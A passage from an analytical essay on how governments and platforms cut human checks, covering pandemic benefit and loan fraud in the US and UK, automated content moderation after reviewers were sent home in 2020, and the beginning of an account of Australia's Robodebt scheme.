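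A delay would also have hurt mainly honest people, some of whom had no savings, and that harm can be harder to undo than fraud. A government can at least try to recover money from a fraudster, but it can't revive a café that closed in May because its loan wouldn't arrive until July. In its *Module 9 Opening Submissions* (2025) to Britain's Covid inquiry, the British Business Bank argues that state guarantees made lenders willing to lend, which kept firms afloat and saved jobs. The bank ran the loan schemes, so it has an interest in defending them, and its argument doesn't establish how many of those firms would have survived if the loans had come more slowly.

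American legislators likewise accepted shortcuts in the hope of recouping improper payments afterwards, according to the House Committee on Small Business' *COVID-19 Pandemic Loan Fraud*. But by May 2023 the states had recovered only $1.2 billion of fraudulent unemployment payments, or about 1% of the estimated fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). Britain has recovered £1.8 billion of the £10.9 billion it estimates it lost to fraud and error across all its pandemic spending, according to the UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026). Anyone who defends paying first therefore has to count most of the fraud as a permanent loss.

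| Programme | What it went without | Instrument | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Proof of past work | Act of Congress, March 2020 | Documents, from January 2021 |
| US disaster loans | Tax records | Same act | Tax records, in 2021 |
| US Paycheck Protection Program | Lender's own verification | Same act and agency rules | Automated screening, in 2021 |
| UK Universal Credit | Identity checks in person, some documents | Internal policy | Most checks, in stages; some still off in mid-2022 |
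| UK Bounce Back Loans | Credit checks, proof of turnover | Scheme rules, on a minister's order | Some data matching, from June 2020 |

Three of the five programmes were new, so they had no existing check to suspend, but they lacked the scrutiny that the same governments applied to ordinary unemployment claims and business loans.

### Unemployment claims with no employer to ask

Normally, a US state checks an unemployment claim against the wages that employers have reported and asks the last employer why the job ended. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered self-employed people and others who didn't qualify for regular benefits, most of whom had no employer who could contradict a false claim. The CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March 2020, let them certify that they were out of work for one of several listed Covid-related reasons. States paid at least a minimum benefit without proof of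 earnings and, until the end of July, added $600 a week. Claims could be backdated to late January, so a thief with someone else's name and Social Security number could collect months of benefits in one payment.

Congress ended self-certification of past work on 27 December 2020. People who applied from 31 January 2021 had 21 days to send evidence of work, and those already on the programme had 90 days. States also had to verify identities. The evidence requirement came about ten months into a programme that closed in September 2021. It did little about earlier payments, because under Labor Department guidance, failing to send evidence was not enough on its own to make a claimant repay benefits for weeks before the new law.

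The Labor Department later estimated that 35.9% of the programme's payments were improper, a category that includes payments to eligible people with missing paperwork as well as fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimated that fraud across all unemployment programmes totalled between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of everything paid.

### Face matching and the video queue

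More than two dozen states hired ID.me, a Virginia company, to verify claimants' identities. The claimant photographed a driving licence or passport and then took a video selfie, and software compared the two faces. If they matched and the other data agreed, the claim went ahead without anyone looking at it. Otherwise, the claimant could join a video call with an ID.me employee, whom the company called a "trusted referee". The referee examined the documents, compared them with the face on screen and decided whether to pass the claimant.

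The call was a real human check, but only for people the software had rejected. Referees could correct a wrong rejection, for example of someone with a poor camera or a new surname, but they never saw the people the software had wrongly accepted. Federal prosecutors charged a New Jersey man who had passed the selfie test under a series of stolen names, wearing wigs, and had collected about $900,000 in Californian benefits. His forged licences carried his own photograph, so the software correctly matched it to his face.

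Two House committees reported in November 2022 that the average wait for a call with a referee in April 2021 had exceeded four hours in 14 of the 21 states then using ID.me, and that the company had given the public a much lower figure. A claimant whom the software wrongly rejected had to stay connected by phone or computer for half a working day to get money that others received in minutes. People with old phones or weak connections were presumably more likely to need the call and less able to stay on it.

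States had brought back identity checks by replacing clerks with software and keeping a small staff of human referees for the cases where it failed. The company had a reason to keep that staff small because referees cost money. A shortage of referees made claimants wait longer but did not show up in the fraud figures.

### Disaster loans and the ban on tax records

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) lends directly to firms after disasters, and can normally check an applicant's stated income against a transcript of its tax return. The CARES Act forbade the agency to require a return or transcript for its Covid disaster loans, and let it approve applicants on a credit score alone. This went further than most suspensions of checks, because even an official who doubted a firm's stated income could not require its tax records.

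Congress repealed the ban in the same December 2020 law that changed the unemployment rules. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) lists the controls the agency then introduced, including verifying tax transcripts and checking applicants against the Treasury's "Do Not Pay" list of people and firms barred from federal money.

Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks and online lenders made about $800 billion of loans, which the government forgave if the firm spent the money mainly on wages. Borrowers supplied payroll documents and certified that they were accurate, and the lender could rely on that certification without checking it. The government guaranteed each loan in full and paid the lender a fee for making it, so a lender that rejected a doubtful applicant gave up income without avoiding any loss. In 2021 the Small Business Administration began screening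 applications against databases before approving them.

Warnings had come through the hotline of the SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The office typically receives 700 to 800 complaints a year, but by early 2021 it had received over 70,000 about the relief programmes, as HSToday's *GAO tells SBA to act on COVID-19 loan fraud* reported.

The Coleman Report's *SBA and COVID-19 Loan Fraud* cites an SBA estimate that 86% of the fraud in the two programmes happened in their first nine months. The agency offers this as evidence that the later controls worked. It may be, but the programmes also lent most of their money in those months, so fraud would have been concentrated there even if the controls had no effect.

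### Suspicious loans at online lenders

Three finance researchers at the University of Texas, John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan, asked whether some payroll lenders had been less careful than others. For *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023) they took the loan records that the SBA had published and compared them with outside data. They used four main indicators of misreporting:

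- The state's register of businesses had no record of the borrower.
- Several borrowers gave the same residential address.
- The loan implied pay per employee far above what the industry paid locally.
- The firm had reported a very different number of jobs when it applied for a disaster-loan grant.

An early version of the study, from 2021, found at least one sign of possible fraud in about 1.8 million of 11.8 million loans. Online lenders made roughly 29% of all the loans but more than half of the suspicious ones, so their loans were about two and a half times as likely to be suspicious as those from traditional banks. The suspicious loans were concentrated at particular online lenders, which is evidence against blaming the technology itself. The government forgave suspicious loans at about the same rate as the rest.

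Suspicious lending by the online firms was also four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme, even though the SBA had added its screening by then. This seems to conflict with the agency's account, but both can be true because the later loans were generally smaller. Still, the increase suggests that the new screening did not stop the kinds of misreporting the researchers measured.

An indicator does not prove fraud, since an honest sole trader may have no need to register, and two brothers can run two real businesses from one house. The researchers tested their indicators against seven others and found that both sets pointed to the same lenders, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences between customers are harder to rule out, because online lenders served many very small firms that banks had neglected, and such firms keep worse records. The study also cannot establish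 what a lender knew, because a lender that ignored obvious forgeries would look the same in the data as one that attracted skilful forgers.

### Bounce Back Loans

A British firm could borrow up to a quarter of its annual turnover, with a maximum of £50,000, under the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which opened on 4 May 2020. The firm stated its own turnover. Small companies did not have to file profit and loss accounts, so lenders had no public record to check this figure against. Lenders still ran their standard fraud and money-laundering checks, but they did not assess whether the borrower could repay, and the government guaranteed the whole loan.

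Officials saw the danger. In his final report on pandemic fraud, *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (HM Treasury, 2025), Tom Hayhoe writes that the business department asked for a ministerial direction, a minister's formal order to proceed despite the written objection of the official accountable for the spending. The British Business Bank sent a similar notice two days before the launch. A direction leaves someone accountable for the decision, but Hayhoe thinks departments then treated it as the end of the discussion when they should have started improving the controls.

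The improvements came after lenders had paid out most of the money. From 2 June lenders could use a shared database to see whether an applicant already had a loan elsewhere. The check became mandatory on 25 June, but lenders had no contractual obligation to run it and got no guidance on it until 25 September. A warning for inactive companies was introduced in July, when 69% of the loans by value had already been paid out. The department began a full assessment of the fraud risk in October. The British Business Bank estimated that up to 2.3% of approved applications were for second or further loans. Hayhoe thought an earlier database check alone could have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds of fraud and error.

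These were all computer checks rather than human ones. They compare one list with another in seconds, so the need to pay quickly does not explain their absence beyond the first few weeks.

In 2021 officials feared that borrowers might fail to repay as much as 60% of Bounce Back Loans, at a cost of up to £27 billion, according to ICAEW's *Fraud in COVID19 support schemes could reach billions*. This was too pessimistic. By September 2025 about 27% of the lending by value was in arrears or default, or the government had already paid the lender. The comparable figure was 4% for a scheme with an 80% guarantee, which left lenders exposed to some of the losses. That exposure may explain the difference, but the scheme also served larger firms, and another scheme that invested in young companies without any guarantee did about as badly as Bounce Back Loans.

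Britain has since checked some borrowers. The government blocks any company with an outstanding Covid loan from dissolving. This has stopped about 250,000 companies, of which about 70,000 have repaid or withdrawn their application to dissolve. By March 2026 the Insolvency Service had disqualified 2,940 directors and secured criminal outcomes against 86 people, the UK government reports. A December 2025 law doubled the time limit for civil claims over Covid fraud to 12 years. Without it, the first claims would have expired in March 2026.

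### Why the loss figures disagree

Every fraud total above is partly an inference. Estimators have used three methods.

The most reliable way to estimate fraud is to draw a random sample of cases, investigate each one thoroughly and scale up the result. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this every year for five or six benefits. For benefits it does not sample, it carries forward an older rate or borrows one from a similar benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). The method can find frauds that the ordinary process missed, but only among the cases in the sample. DWP leaves out claims that have already ended, so the sample misses someone who took a few payments under a false name and vanished.

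A second method is to count cases with warning signs. The SBA's inspector general applied 11 indicators, such as a suspicious phone number or email address, to 22.1 million loans and grants. It counted any that triggered at least one indicator as potentially fraudulent, and 4.5 million did, according to The Washington Times (2023). SBA OIG's *Fraud Landscape* (2023) put the total at more than $200 billion, at least 17% of the money, with $136 billion in disaster loans and $64 billion in payroll loans. CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans* noted that the same office had earlier given figures of $86 billion and $20 billion. The figures rose because the office had expanded its search of the same loans.

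The SBA objected that its inspector general had presented potential fraud as likely fraud, and estimated likely fraud at about $36 billion. It also pointed out that only 12% of disaster lending had gone to borrowers who were behind on their payments, against an alleged fraud rate of 34%. That comparison is a reasonable check on the higher figure but a weak one in itself, because a borrower who lied about turnover may still repay and an honest one may go bankrupt.

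The third method, extrapolation, applies a rate from one programme to another. GAO first estimated unemployment fraud at over $60 billion by applying the lower bound of the fraud rate in the regular programme to all pandemic unemployment spending. It advised caution about the result. The figure was almost certainly too low, because the regular programme had employers to consult and the new one did not. GAO later used samples of pandemic claims, with a statistical model to fill the gaps, and produced an estimate about twice as high, which the Labor Department thought was too high.

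| Programme | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | $5.3 billion | Fraud that states had identified |
| US unemployment | Over $60 billion | Extrapolation from the regular programme |
| US unemployment | $100–135 billion | Samples and a model |
| US disaster and payroll loans | About $36 billion | The SBA's count of likely fraud |
| US disaster and payroll loans | Over $200 billion | At least one of 11 warning signs |
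| UK Bounce Back Loans | £4.9 billion | Sample of 1,067 loans, 2021 |
| UK Bounce Back Loans | £1.9 billion | Loans that lenders flagged |

The lowest figure for unemployment fraud, which MeriTalk reported, counts the fraud that states found themselves. It may depend as much on how hard they looked as on how much fraud there was. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Pandemic unemployment fraud estimates double to $100-135 billion* attributes a much higher figure, $400 billion, to unnamed outside experts. Blake Hall, the chief executive of ID.me, had given the same figure in 2021, when his company was selling identity checks to the states. The 2022 congressional investigation found no sound basis for his claim.

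The British loan figures diverge for another reason. The sample in the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021) was taken when few borrowers had begun to repay. Mark Cheeseman, who runs the Public Sector Fraud Authority, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner* (2026) that the national total excludes loans obtained fraudulently but later repaid. That total therefore measures losses, whereas the sample included fraudulent loans that borrowers might later repay. The lenders' count is liable to miss fraud, because a fully guaranteed lender gains little from looking for it. The current official fraud estimate for the scheme is up to £2.8 billion.

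Cheeseman also said the £10.9 billion figure for all British schemes is probably too low because the estimates left some areas of risk unmeasured. Hayhoe told the same hearing that he could give a lower limit for the fraud but would struggle to give an upper one.

### Universal Credit, checked afterwards

DWP called its relaxed procedure "Trust and Protect". Staff verified identities by telephone instead of in person and asked for less evidence of rent and other circumstances. The change had no basis in legislation (Hall, *Reverification of universal credit awards*), so it had no expiry date. The department says it told claimants on the phone that it would ask for more evidence later.

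DWP estimated that it overpaid 26.6% of the money on claims made between March and June 2020, compared with 10.9% on claims from before the pandemic, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2022). The easements probably caused only part of this increase. The surge in claims also brought in different people, many of them self-employed, and the overpayment rate had already risen every year since the benefit began. By Higgs's test, some of the increase was a continuation of that trend.

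Starting in early 2021, around 1,500 DWP staff spent six months rechecking about 900,000 claims that the department considered at risk. They reapplied three of the suspended checks, one of which compared claims with child benefit records, and found something wrong in 11% of cases. Rightsnet (2021), a news service for welfare advisers, reports that officials valued the results at about £400 million. That is more than £500,000 for each year of staff time, so the review easily repaid its cost to the department.

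The review was also incomplete. Staff prioritised live claims and did not review another 433,000 of the riskier claims, which had begun early in the pandemic and ended before January 2021. The annual sample leaves out claims of this kind too, so fraud by people who left early was neither corrected nor measured. Among the claims that stayed open, much of the error remained after the review. DWP was overpaying claims from the height of the pandemic by 28.4% in 2020–21 and still by 21% in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2022-23* (2023).

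The review was hard on some honest people. DWP sent its requests through the online journal that claimants use to manage their benefit, and gave them 14 days to reply. If they did not reply, it suspended payment, and after another month it could close the claim. *Demands to repay*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, describes requests to people who had stopped claiming and no longer read their journals. Some first learned of the problem months later, from a letter saying they owed thousands of pounds. The Independent reported that DWP had asked claimants to photograph themselves outside their homes holding a local newspaper.

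The legal dispute was over whether DWP could reclaim a whole award because the claimant missed a deadline for sending evidence. When a claimant fails to send evidence, DWP may end the award from the date it suspended payment, but no debt arises for earlier months. To reclaim the earlier money, DWP has to show that the original decision was wrong. In cases that CPAG saw, DWP instead treated the missing evidence as proof that the person had never qualified and demanded the whole award back, which CPAG considers unlawful.

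DWP told 125,000 people that they had not been eligible, and nearly 15,000 of them disputed it, according to The Independent's *Thousands fight demand to return universal credit*. The number of disputes is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong, because a disputed decision may be correct and some people missed the deadline for challenging a decision they had never seen. DWP's 11% also cannot be read as a fraud rate, since it may include correct claims from people who did not answer as well as false ones.

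The missing check harmed some of the people the easement was meant to protect, and victims of identity theft fared worst. DWP wrongly asked an estimated 4,000 people to repay money that thieves had claimed in their names, and took repayments automatically from about 300 of them. Another 5,363 people lost their existing benefits because a thief's claim had cancelled their own, and they waited an average of two and a half weeks for DWP to restore their payments.

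DWP has since gone much further with Targeted Case Review, which it began in 2022 and in which staff re-examine live Universal Credit claims. By March 2025 the review had about 6,000 staff and had covered 1.15 million claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. Over the same year the overpayment rate fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Of the five programmes, this one has come closest to restoring its checks in practice, but it took five years and a far larger staff than the first review.

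### What a two-week delay would have cost

The British figures allow a rough comparison of the two policies. Suppose 1,000 people claim Universal Credit in the same week and the average award is £160 a week, an invented but realistic figure. The office can check everyone first, which delays all payments by two weeks, or pay at once and check later.

Without the check, 26.6% of the money is overpaid, and with it, 10.9%. The check therefore saves 15.7% of £160,000, or about £25,000 a week. The delay holds up two weeks of correct payments, which is 2 × £160,000 × 73.4%, or about £235,000. Claimants get this money eventually, so what they lose is the harm that lateness does, such as interest on a payday loan or a charge for unpaid rent. If *h* is the harm for each pound delayed, paying first is the better policy when

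*h* × £235,000 > £25,000 × weeks until the check.

| Check applied after | Extra overpayment | Break-even harm per £1 delayed | If the check stops only half the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | £100,000 | £0.43 | £0.21 |
| 8 weeks | £201,000 | £0.86 | £0.43 |
| 40 weeks | £1,005,000 | £4.28 | £2.14 |

The 40-week row roughly matches the case of someone who claimed in late March 2020, since DWP began its review the following January. The harm from a delay stops growing once the delay ends, but the overpayments continue every week. A family with no savings might well suffer 43p of harm for each pound that arrives a fortnight late. An average of more than £4 per pound delayed is hard to believe, even allowing for a few evictions that cost thousands. On these figures, the case for paying first is strong if the check follows within a month or two, but weak if it comes ten months later.

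Several assumptions instead raise the break-even harm. The table treats every claim as lasting until the check and ignores money that DWP recovered. It also assumes that two weeks would have been enough for the checks. With jobcentres closed and the caseload doubling, the queue might have lasted eight weeks, which would have delayed four times as much money and cut the break-even harm in the last row to about £1.07. No official body seems to have measured *h*, the most important number. Auditors have estimated the overpayments every year, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the harm that late payment does to claimants.

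Later schemes suggest that better preparation can reduce the fraud without restoring every old check. An audit of a British fund for zoos led officials to tighten its controls, and estimated fraud and error fell from 15.8% to 1.68%. The SBA says it designed its 2021 grants for restaurants and entertainment venues using lessons from 2020, and it estimates fraud in both at well below 1%. However, Congress created the venue grants in December 2020, and theatres did not receive the first money until the end of May 2021.

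## Automated content moderation after reviewers were sent home in 2020

When the large social media companies sent their reviewers home in March 2020, outsiders could follow some of the effects within months, because people often complain when their videos disappear and the companies regularly publish counts of what they take down and put back. Governments that paid first and checked later were slow to learn of their mistakes, because a fraudster who receives money has no reason to complain.

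### Flag, decision and appeal

Software scans each YouTube video at upload and flags it if it may break the rules, and viewers can flag it later. A reviewer normally then watches the flagged video and removes it, restricts it or leaves it up. If the video is removed, its creator can appeal to a more senior reviewer who did not make the first decision. YouTube lets software act alone on spam, on copies of videos that reviewers have already banned, and on videos where it detects a violation with high confidence. Creators get a warning for a first offence and a "strike" for each later one, and YouTube closes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days.

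A reviewer's decision and an appeal are both human checks, but the decision protects every creator whose video the software flags, while an appeal helps only those who notice the removal and object.

According to The Verge's *YouTube took down more videos than ever last quarter* (2020), reviewers worked in offices set up to keep users' data and disturbing videos from leaking, so they could not simply take the work home. Each company cut back a different part of the moderation process.

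| Company | Human check cut back | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Decision before removal, for some videos | Appeals, more slowly; most strikes still needed a reviewer |
| Facebook | Decision before removal, for more posts; most appeals | Review of the most sensitive categories |
| Twitter (now X) | Decision before many kinds of action | Permanent suspensions |

Facebook moved the review of suicide, self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism content from contractors to its own full-time employees, Michigan Public reported in *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* (2020). Users who disagreed with a removal could say so, but Facebook told them it probably would not review the post again.

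All three companies predicted errors. YouTube warned that it would remove "some videos that may not violate policies". Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* quotes Facebook's statement that "we expect to make more mistakes". Twitter said its systems could lack the context that its staff supplied.

### What YouTube's reinstatements imply

With few reviewers, YouTube let software remove suspected violations. Removing only the videos that reviewers had time to judge would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos up. YouTube explained the choice in August 2020 in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. The table compares the first full quarter under this policy with the quarter before it, and with a later quarter that Google's *Transparency Report* showed in March 2025.

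| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 | 72,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% | 15% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 6.7 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

Between the first two quarters, appeals to YouTube rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 119,000. If the original volume of appeals kept succeeding at the first-quarter rate, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. This figure is approximate because YouTube counts a reinstatement in the quarter when it happens, even if the appeal came earlier.

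YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed that spring, but the share it removed wrongly was almost certainly higher. Let *e* be the error rate among removals that nobody appealed. Then

error rate = (reinstated videos + *e* × removals not appealed) ÷ all removals.

If every unappealed removal was correct, the overall error rate is 1.4%. If 5% of them were wrong, it is 6.3%. If they were wrong as often as appealed removals, it is 49%, or about 5.6 million videos. That is surely too high, since people who know they broke the rules seldom appeal. But many innocent creators also had little reason to appeal. YouTube usually gave no strikes for removals that no reviewer had seen, so a creator whose video was wrongly removed usually lost only the video. And 44% of the removed videos had no views, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020).

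YouTube says that in normal times its reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos every quarter, which gives another clue to the size of *e*. If the software had removed just one million videos that spring that reviewers would have cleared, the error rate would have been nearly 9%. YouTube may have avoided many of these errors by removing only the videos its software rated most suspicious, but it has not published the figures needed to check this.

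### Fewer corrections at Facebook

Using restorations to measure accuracy in the same way gives a misleading result for Instagram, which Facebook owns. EFF, a digital-rights group, compared the company's figures for posts removed as terrorist content. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts and restored 690, most of them after an appeal. In the second quarter, when its reviewers were away, it removed more than 380,000, received no appeals and restored 70. The share restored fell by a factor of more than eight, more likely because users could not appeal mistakes than because Instagram made fewer of them.

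Facebook's main platform restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts it removed as terrorist content that quarter, none of them after an appeal. Facebook may have found a software fault and reversed a large batch of removals at once, which would not help someone whose post was removed because of an isolated error.

Moderation software removed too much, but Facebook also took action on far fewer posts in categories where the software depended heavily on people. The figures below come from the company's reports and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

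| Posts acted on, 2020 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

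Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for this work, attributed the falls to the shortage of reviewers (Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). Facebook had reserved these categories for its full-time employees, but action on self-injury posts on Instagram still fell by almost four-fifths. It had returned to its earlier level by the autumn, although Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, said review capacity was still reduced. On Facebook itself, action on self-injury posts fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, but this fall is harder to interpret because the number had already dropped from 5 million the quarter before.

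These figures count the company's actions, and a fall could in principle mean that people posted harmful material less often. Companies usually check this by having reviewers examine a random sample of what users see, so the absence of reviewers also made the damage it was causing harder to measure. Facebook could not do this check for graphic violence or adult nudity that quarter, and YouTube could not review all of its samples for four weeks in March and April.

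### How good an experiment it was

Brookings' *COVID 19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* described the episode as an experiment. Companies normally withdraw reviewers where they trust the software most, which makes automation look safer than it would be elsewhere. In March 2020, however, an epidemic removed reviewers from nearly every kind of content at once, for a reason unrelated to the software's quality. The episode therefore resembles a natural experiment, in which outside events do roughly what a researcher would have done on purpose.

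However, no large platform kept its reviewers at work to serve as a comparison, and several other things changed too. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. YouTube's extra errors therefore reflect both the missing reviewers and its decision to remove videos on weaker evidence. People were also spending more time online and posting about a new disease, and Twitter widened its definition of harmful content. Facebook extended its hate-speech software to more languages, which may account for much of the rise in its hate-speech removals.

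The size of the increase in YouTube's removals also depends on the baseline. Removals rose by 87% from the first quarter, but by only 27% from the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

The falls at Instagram are better evidence of the effect of losing reviewers than the rise in removals at YouTube. Heavier use and improving software should both have increased the number of self-injury posts that Instagram acted on, so they cannot explain a drop and may have hidden part of it. The number also recovered as reviewers came back. For YouTube, the doubling of the success rate on appeal is better evidence than the number of removals, because a surge in uploads would not by itself make appeals more likely to succeed. But looser standards of evidence for removal would, so the success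 rate does not measure how often the software makes mistakes when used cautiously.

Some of the harm does not appear in these counts. Digitális Szabadság's *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (2020), a copy of a Politico report, describes how platforms closed scores of accounts that Syrian activists had been using to document possible war crimes. The activists often had no right of appeal. In France, campaigners counted over 40% more hate speech on Twitter and found that the company removed less than 12% of it.

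### Which reviewers came back

YouTube began to reverse its policy in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back reviewers because they made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Tubefilter asked how many of the roughly 10,000 reviewers had returned and when the rest would return, but reported no answer.

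By the later quarter in the YouTube table, reinstatements had fallen back to nearly their old share of removals, which is consistent with the return of human review. But better software could have produced the same result with fewer reviewers. Creators were also appealing almost twice as often, and if the additional appeals were weaker, the success rate of appeals would have fallen even if decisions were no more accurate.

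In August 2020, Facebook announced in *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) that automated systems would replace human reviewers as the first check "across all types of violations". Reviewers would see fewer reports of minor offences and spend more time on appeals and on testing the software. Twitter had presented its greater use of automation as temporary, but about two years later a spokeswoman told the Washington Free Beacon that it would continue, without saying whether human review would increase. The Free Beacon's article, *Social Media Companies Blame COVID for Erroneous Content Removals*, also reported that Facebook was still telling many users it lacked the staff to hear their appeals. A Facebook spokesman said the company allowed appeals in "the vast majority of cases" but gave no figures.

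None of the three seems to have later reviewed all of that spring's removals. A creator who did not appeal in time lost the video permanently, even if it had broken no rule.

In April 2020, EFF warned that "protocols adopted in times of crisis often persist when the crisis is over" (quoted in Gerrard, 2020, *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*). Facebook's appeals fit this ratchet pattern. But Tushnet's account fits Facebook's wider change at least as well, because technology companies had said for years that they wanted software to do more of this work. Higgs's test also requires a comparison with the earlier trend. Software was already the first to flag roughly 88% of the videos YouTube removed in the spring of 2018, and 95% two years later. Automated detection was therefore well advanced before the epidemic, but the epidemic abruptly changed who made the removal decisions.

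One argument against restoring every reviewer's job is that the work exposes people to violence and child abuse all day. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators for damage to their mental health. If software can correctly remove a known abuse video, having a person watch it again harms that person and prevents very little.

### Cuts that the pandemic did not cause

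The largest later cuts came when reviewers could work in offices again. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff within days. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that Twitter, by then called X, had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% since the purchase, and its trust and safety engineers by 80%. The company was short of money and Musk wanted less moderation. Better software is a poor explanation for the cuts, since X also dismissed most of the engineers who built it.

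TikTok's cuts have a stronger link to technology. It dismissed hundreds of workers in Malaysia in October 2024, many of them moderators, and put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025. The company said automation already took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. But it planned to move some of the British work to other European offices and outside contractors, which suggests it wanted fewer reviewers and cheaper ones. The British announcement came a week before a planned vote on union recognition in London.

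In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that one or two in every ten of its removals the previous month might have been mistakes. It stopped using software to search for less serious violations and began waiting for users to report them. This reduced wrongful removals without restoring human review of each removal, and it presumably left more harmful posts up. In March 2026, however, Meta said that newer AI systems would let it rely less on outside contractors for review over the next few years.

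The pandemic can therefore explain the sudden changes of spring 2020 and Facebook's limits on appeals while staff were short. It explains little of what happened at X. At TikTok and Meta, it may have contributed by giving the industry practice at running with fewer reviewers, but no published figure separates the effect of that practice from the effect of better models, which would have tempted companies to cut reviewers anyway.

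### What the European filings record

Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to report each restriction they impose, the reason for it, and the role of automation. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of these reports from the previous 180 days and classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to social media because, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA statements of reasons*, most of the reports come from Google Shopping, which files one whenever it delists a product.

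For social media alone, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own summary reports. The platforms also had to state their automated systems' precision, normally the share of removals that were correct, and recall, the share of violations the systems caught.

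| Platform | Decisions as marked in the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Mostly fully automated | 98% | 94% |
| Facebook | None fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | None fully automated | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | Less automation than in its own report | 86% | 0.15% |
| X | Nearly all manual | 99.8% | 99% |

Several of these entries are hard to believe. X marked nearly every decision as manual, although it made many of them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no individual decision as fully automated. YouTube's recall figure would mean its software missed more than 99% of violations, so YouTube probably defined recall differently. The platforms' order in the table may reflect how they fill in the form as much as how they moderate.

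Even so, YouTube's precision figure implies that about 14 in every 100 automated removals were wrong. In the later quarter, YouTube reinstated fewer than one in 100 of all its removals. The two figures cover different periods and places, but such a wide gap is another reason to treat reinstatements as a minimum count of wrongful removals.

The Act does not require a person to approve removals in advance, but it forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means, so European law now guarantees a human check on appeal. At YouTube's later appeal rate, that check would cover about five in every 100 removals. Because creators choose which removals to appeal, it is more likely to find mistakes than a review of a random sample of the same size. But the reviewer already knows that the video was removed, and automation bias may lead them to favour the automated decision.

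## Official inquiries into checks removed to cut costs

Australia's welfare department, Michigan's unemployment agency and the aircraft maker Boeing all cut back human checks, mainly to save money and time. Nobody had declared an emergency, so there was no end date on which the checks would automatically return. All three cuts ended in scandal, and investigators with the power to demand documents later worked out in detail what had happened.

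### Robodebt and the averaged payslip

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. The tax office separately records each person's earnings for the year. Before the Department of Human Services claimed a debt based on a discrepancy between the two records, a compliance officer investigated it, for example by asking the person or the employer for payslips. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). They did not examine most discrepancies because there were too few officers.

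In 2015 the department introduced an automated process later known as Robodebt. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the result was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who could not explain it received a demand for repayment. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 cases a week. The department no longer had to obtain payslips, and people had to find their own, sometimes from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year.

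Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and the department deducts 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules had more steps.) A casual worker has no shifts for half the tax year, correctly reports no income, and receives A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. She then finds work, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, and the software calculates:

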